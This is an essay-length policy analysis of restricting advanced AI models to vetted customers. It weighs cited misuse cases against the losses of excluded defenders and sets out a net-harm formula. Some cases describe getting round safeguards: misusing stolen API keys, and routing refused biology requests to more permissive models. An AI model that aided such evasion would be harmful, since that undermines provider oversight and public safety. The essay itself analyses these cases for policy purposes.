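Many people think the government should win this argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and an army cannot plan around a supplier that may object halfway through an operation. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the Trump administration in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, grants that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. The appeals court's majority likewise wrote that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks. A company's limits can also be bad. Another chief executive might refuse to let the military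 use a model to defend an ally, and few people would want him to make that decision.

This is a good argument against letting a vendor approve operations one by one, but a weaker one against a limit published beforehand, because the government can read the limit and buy from someone else. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and former national security officials who backed Anthropic made the same point. The appeal to elected government also assumes that legislators have decided what the military may do with AI, and that someone independent can find out whether it obeys. Amodei complained that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

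Congress could pass a law setting rules for both disputed uses, and those rules would apply to every vendor's product. Someone would still have to check compliance, but an inspector general or a court with the right clearances could do this instead of the vendor. Claude Gov already scores requests for risk, and either body could read those scores without showing them to Anthropic.

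## Whether excluding everyone else lowers total harm

Restricting a model to vetted customers can keep it from criminals and still increase total harm, if it also keeps the model from people who would have used it to protect themselves. A fair amount of public evidence covers who misuses AI, and some covers the flaws that defenders with access fixed, but very little covers what defenders without access lost.

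### Who misuses AI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains the largest set of recent cases. It describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The table groups some of them by who was responsible.

| Responsible | Example | If a customer list had covered the model they used |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal hackers | Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters gang took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software provider | It would have stopped those without stolen access |
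| Scammers | A Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 fake dating profiles that talked to at least 25,000 people | Little effect, since older models can write such messages |
| Individuals | A lone French-speaking activist got inside at least 14 political and media organisations | Little effect, since he used stolen access |
| Hostile states | Russian spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | It would have slowed them |
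| Suppliers to governments | A consultant built a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | No effect if the list admitted the agency |
| Approved customers | No published case | No effect |

Some of these people never signed up as customers. The activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such requests appear to the provider to come from the key's owner, so a list of approved customers doesn't stop someone who has stolen a key from one of them.

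Restrictions have kept out at least one determined criminal. A Russian-speaking hacker who had previously extorted hotel booking firms attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. He tried more than a dozen routes, and none worked. However, the group that used a contractor's access to Mythos in April got in on the first day.

Many other known cases involve fraud or propaganda, which limiting hacking models to vetted customers would barely affect. Three of the eight case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are scams, and four are covert influence operations. The ten cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) include a probable job scam from Cambodia and influence attempts possibly linked to Russia and Iran. This year, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign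 hijacking ChatGPT* described a Cambodian network that ran romance fraud and fake investments. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that Russian operatives set up a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they worked for.

Fraud also accounts for most of the money in the official figures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports that the FBI received 22,364 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses from AI-enabled fraud of nearly $893 million. That is about 5% of all online fraud losses reported to the FBI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of it to investment scams and adds that the FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low. One possible reason is that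 some victims never learn they were chatting with a machine.

The evidence of harm is better for hacking skills, which the 2026 lists restrict. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second login check in a popular administration tool, and the criminals planned to use it on a large scale. Google warned the vendor and may have prevented the attack. Google also saw a North Korean team send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them.

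*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account on who the user was, how much the model contributed and how much damage could follow. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though the paper says better detection may explain part of the rise. Two-thirds of the users (560) had the model write malware, but only 54 used it to move through a network they had already entered. Those 54 had the highest average risk scores.

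#### What the cases leave out

Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse that Anthropic described in September involved its Fable or Mythos models. The restrictions and safeguards may have worked, or attackers may have been content with older models, which had been available for longer. Either way, restricting Mythos to a list of vetted customers would not have prevented the harm that people did with Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. It could only have prevented the extra harm they would have done with the stronger model, which can't be measured from threat reports because they cover only attacks that happened.

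The cases are also poor evidence of how misuse divides between criminals and states. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones, which would tend to favor foreign spying over petty fraud, and says they are not typical. Guru and colleagues likewise chose accounts they knew a lot about. Each company sees only its own service, and Google does not think the criminals with the zero-day exploit used its Gemini model.

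Users in countries where a company does not sell are especially likely to appear among the accounts it closes. Anthropic bans use from China, so it can close an account there without showing that the user did any harm. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Approved government customers, by contrast, hardly appear, but that is little evidence of how they behave. Anthropic can't see requests on the Pentagon's classified systems. Unlike spyware, a model that sorts through a reporter's messages for an official leaves no traces on the reporter's phone. Outsiders are therefore least likely to discover the kind of AI abuse that a government-only list would permit.

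### What chosen defenders found and fixed

By 22 May, about 50 Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and judged that the model raised false alarms at a lower rate than human testers. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in one Firefox release, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find two releases before. A partner bank also used Mythos Preview to help detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

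These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company does not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed. They appear to have fixed many. A release by the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle reported fixing flaws several times faster than before.

Outsiders can check more of Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. By May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic staff, assessed 1,752 of those rated serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

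Fixing them went far more slowly. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws by then, and they had fixed 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. That left nearly 1,300 serious flaws with no known fix. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report them more slowly because they could not keep up. Anthropic pointed out that it was still early in the usual 90-day disclosure period and that it had probably missed some fixes.

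Later counts by VulnCheck, a security company that tracks software flaws, suggest that the backlog grew. The figures cover flaws of every severity.

| Count published | Possible flaws found | Marked as fixed | Withdrawn | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 | 245 | 2 |
| 9 November | 37,966 | 217 | 419 | 1,654 |

The September row comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), and the November row from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026). In those two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but recorded only 15 more fixes. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had to read all 34 published reports and rejected 19 of them as not being vulnerabilities.

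The contrast between 38,000 findings and 217 fixes made headlines, including *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). But Anthropic had not yet reported most of the 38,000 to maintainers, who can't fix flaws nobody has told them about. A fairer comparison uses the 2,096 flaws that the September ledger listed as reported to maintainers, or about ten for each recorded fix. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, also objects that only the open-source work is visible from outside, so the count leaves out whatever Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own products and quietly patches. These missing fixes may well outnumber the recorded ones, since the companies have paid staff to do the repairs.

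Results from a publicly available model support the same explanation. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a tool based on Claude Opus 4.7. These customers were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for a volunteer. Who owns the code and has time to fix it seems to matter at least as much as how strong the model is.

### What the excluded lost

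Within two days of the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, more than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences before attackers caught up, and that the ban left them less time to do so.

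Gloster also pointed out that companies' security teams employ many foreigners, so a ban by nationality can split a team and slow its repairs. She thought it might also push people into less visible workarounds. That would make misuse harder to notice, because the provider knows less about who is asking when requests go through a colleague's account.

The executives and advisers did not quantify the damage, and some of them had a commercial interest in getting the models back. Defenders also kept their other tools, including Claude Opus and OpenAI's public models, so they lost only the advantage the suspended models had over those. Two weeks without new reports probably delayed repairs to open-source software very little, because maintainers already had more reports than they could handle. A company that fixes its own code quickly would have lost more.

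Far less is publicly known about how the suspension affected smaller countries and volunteer maintainers. A small country's cyber defence agency lost access because of a decision it had no say in, and it may have had no domestic model to use instead. Volunteers rarely have anyone to write to the commerce secretary for them. The lack of press comment from them is therefore weak evidence that they lost little.

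Some exclusion continues after a public release. Fable 5 passes risky security requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would be diverted too. Outsiders who defend networks therefore still have a weaker tool than the companies and governments on the restricted list, of which Axios counted more than 200.

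### A formula for the net effect

The gains and losses can be added up if all harm is measured in one unit, such as the damage from a typical hospital break-in. The comparison is between a restricted release and an open release of the same model with ordinary safeguards. Four quantities matter:

- M is the misuse by outsiders that the list prevents each month.
- D is the harm each month that excluded defenders suffer because they lack the model.
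- T is the number of months until outsiders get a substitute.
- P is the later harm that people avoid because of fixes made during the delay. It includes only fixes that an open release would not have produced in time.

Each month of restriction prevents M and costs D, so T months are worth T × (M − D). The fixes add P, which lasts after the restriction has stopped working:

Net gain = T(M − D) + P

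If the list also excludes governments that would have abused the model, preventing that abuse is a further benefit. Abuse by governments on the list doesn't affect the comparison, because it would be the same with or without the restriction.

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula behaves. They are not estimates.

| Situation | M | D | T | P | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
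| Substitute after six months | 7.5 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 6 × 2.5 + 10 = 25 |
| Substitute after three months | 7.5 | 5 | 3 | 7.5 | 3 × 2.5 + 7.5 = 15 |
| More defenders shut out | 7.5 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 6 × (−0.5) + 10 = 7 |
| More defenders shut out, nothing fixed | 7.5 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 6 × (−0.5) = −3 |
| The same for a year | 7.5 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 12 × (−0.5) = −6 |

Halving the delay reduces the gain from 25 to 15, but the list still lowers total harm. P falls by only a quarter because defenders would presumably repair the worst flaws first. When the list shuts out more defenders, it produces a net loss of 3 over six months, and the whole gain of 7 comes from the fixes. If nobody fixes anything, the list increases total harm, and a longer delay doubles that increase.

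T therefore mostly determines the size of the gain or loss. Whether the result is a gain or a loss depends on how M compares with D and on what defenders do with the time. T can also decide this when the list causes more harm than it prevents each month but still produces fixes. With D at 8 and P fixed at 10, the monthly loss of 0.5 would cancel the benefit after 20 months.

The formula also helps decide when to end a restriction. Suppose D is 8 and the fixes are worth 7.5 after three months and 10 after six. The second three months add fixes worth 2.5 and cause 1.5 in harm, so extending the restriction lowers total harm. If the fixes had added only 1 in that time, the developer should have opened the model after three months.

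In real cases, T, M and D vary. For advanced hacking skills, T is perhaps six months for attackers who wait for an open model, but close to zero for a state that steals the weights. M shrinks when outsiders borrow access, and both M and D change as other models improve. The formula also leaves out costs such as the money companies spend to win officials' favour.

P is smaller than the number of flaws found might suggest, because a fix prevents harm only after people install it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so keeping the flaw secret while developers prepare a fix is less useful. If details leak, finding thousands of flaws and repairing them slowly could even help attackers.

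### Governments alone, or private defenders too

For a model that finds software flaws, a government-only list does badly on most of these quantities. M may be slightly higher than under a broader list, because fewer people have access that others could steal or borrow. But D is high, since hospitals, banks, utilities and software companies all lack access. P is low because governments do not own most of the code that needs fixing. An agency could report flaws to the software's makers, but one that also breaks into networks has a reason to keep the most useful flaws secret. Such a list could easily do more harm than an open release, even if no government on it abused the model.

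Adding private defenders lowers D and raises P, but it also slightly lowers M. The purpose-based proposals give the first places to organisations whose repairs protect many others, which the formula supports. One fix by the maker of a widely used browser can protect hundreds of millions of people, while a bank that only checks its own systems mostly protects its customers.

By this measure, Glasswing probably produced a net gain, though nobody can show it. Its partners include firms whose software most people use, and those firms could fix it themselves. The restriction on Mythos Preview also ended within a few months for most purposes. Glasswing was weakest in open source, where it gave defenders many more findings but not many more people to fix them. Paying maintainers would have raised P there more than admitting another hundred companies.

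A developer can also reduce D without adding to the list of approved users by restricting only some of a model's skills. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security firm Sublime Security, told Bloomberg Government that there is a "huge delta" between understanding a flaw and using it as a weapon. If so, a developer could let everyone use a model to find flaws in their own code but let only approved users write exploits with it. This would give excluded defenders most of what they need while still denying attackers some of what they want. The division is imperfect because finding a flaw is the first step towards exploiting it.

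The result is different for spyware. D and P are both close to zero, because private buyers have no defensive use for it and the vendor wants the flaws it exploits to stay open. A government-only rule therefore does less harm than selling Pegasus to anyone who can pay, as long as criminals lack a substitute. But open sale is a low standard for comparison, and the formula doesn't show whether a ban would be better still.

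### When there is nothing to patch

Software is unusual because defenders can remove the weakness an attacker needs, so a few months of restricted access can have a lasting effect.

Defences against a new pathogen, such as vaccines, drugs and systems that detect outbreaks early, usually take years to develop and distribute. For biological skills, P is therefore small over a short delay such as six months, and most of the benefit comes from T × M. M could still be very large, since a single engineered epidemic might kill more people than any cyberattack. So a restriction may be worth having, but it has to last much longer than six months, and most of its benefit ends when a substitute arrives.

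Anthropic's threat report contains some evidence on how soon that may be. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The request came through a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not sell. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and then changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other companies, which made T practically zero for those requests.

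Restrictions on the best model can, however, reduce the help a person gets even when weaker models remain available. In another case, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu sent Claude thousands of messages over several weeks. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked the work, so the researcher had to use the weakest models, which Anthropic judged to have helped only a little, mainly with data analysis and study design.

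D is also high in biology because the same knowledge helps develop medicines. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists in its cases meant harm, and two of them were redesigning venoms and toxins largely for medical purposes. A classifier can't detect a scientist's intent from the text. The company concludes that advanced biological skills should be available only through "trusted user programs", which check the person and the institution as well as the request.

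A government-only list would select the wrong institutions here. Several of the cases involved state-funded programmes, and one of the projects was to take place at a military research institute. The list would include such an institute but exclude a university hospital working on a vaccine. Approval would have to depend on the laboratory's safety record, its openness and what it plans to do.

A customer list is least suited to reducing harm from surveillance. Much of the work is translating, summarising, writing software and matching names, which older and open models do well enough, so T is close to zero. P is also close to zero because defenders have no equivalent of a software patch for details that can be used against a dissident, such as relatives, an accent or a phone number.

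In Mali, an account ban came too late to stop a surveillance system. A single Claude subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used the model to write most of a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national phone networks. The system can produce a file on any number, and the subscriber removed the check for a warrant at the operator's request. Anthropic closed the account, but the system kept running because it uses other AI models on the intelligence service's own computers.

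The people who do most harm with surveillance also tend to work for governments. Anthropic linked Claude accounts to a Chinese municipal police unit that tracked a prominent dissident's social media account, and to two Iranian security units, one of which claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year. A rule that admits any state agency would admit all three. Refusing bad governments can prevent some abuse (the last term in the formula), but only where they cannot get the same help from an open model.
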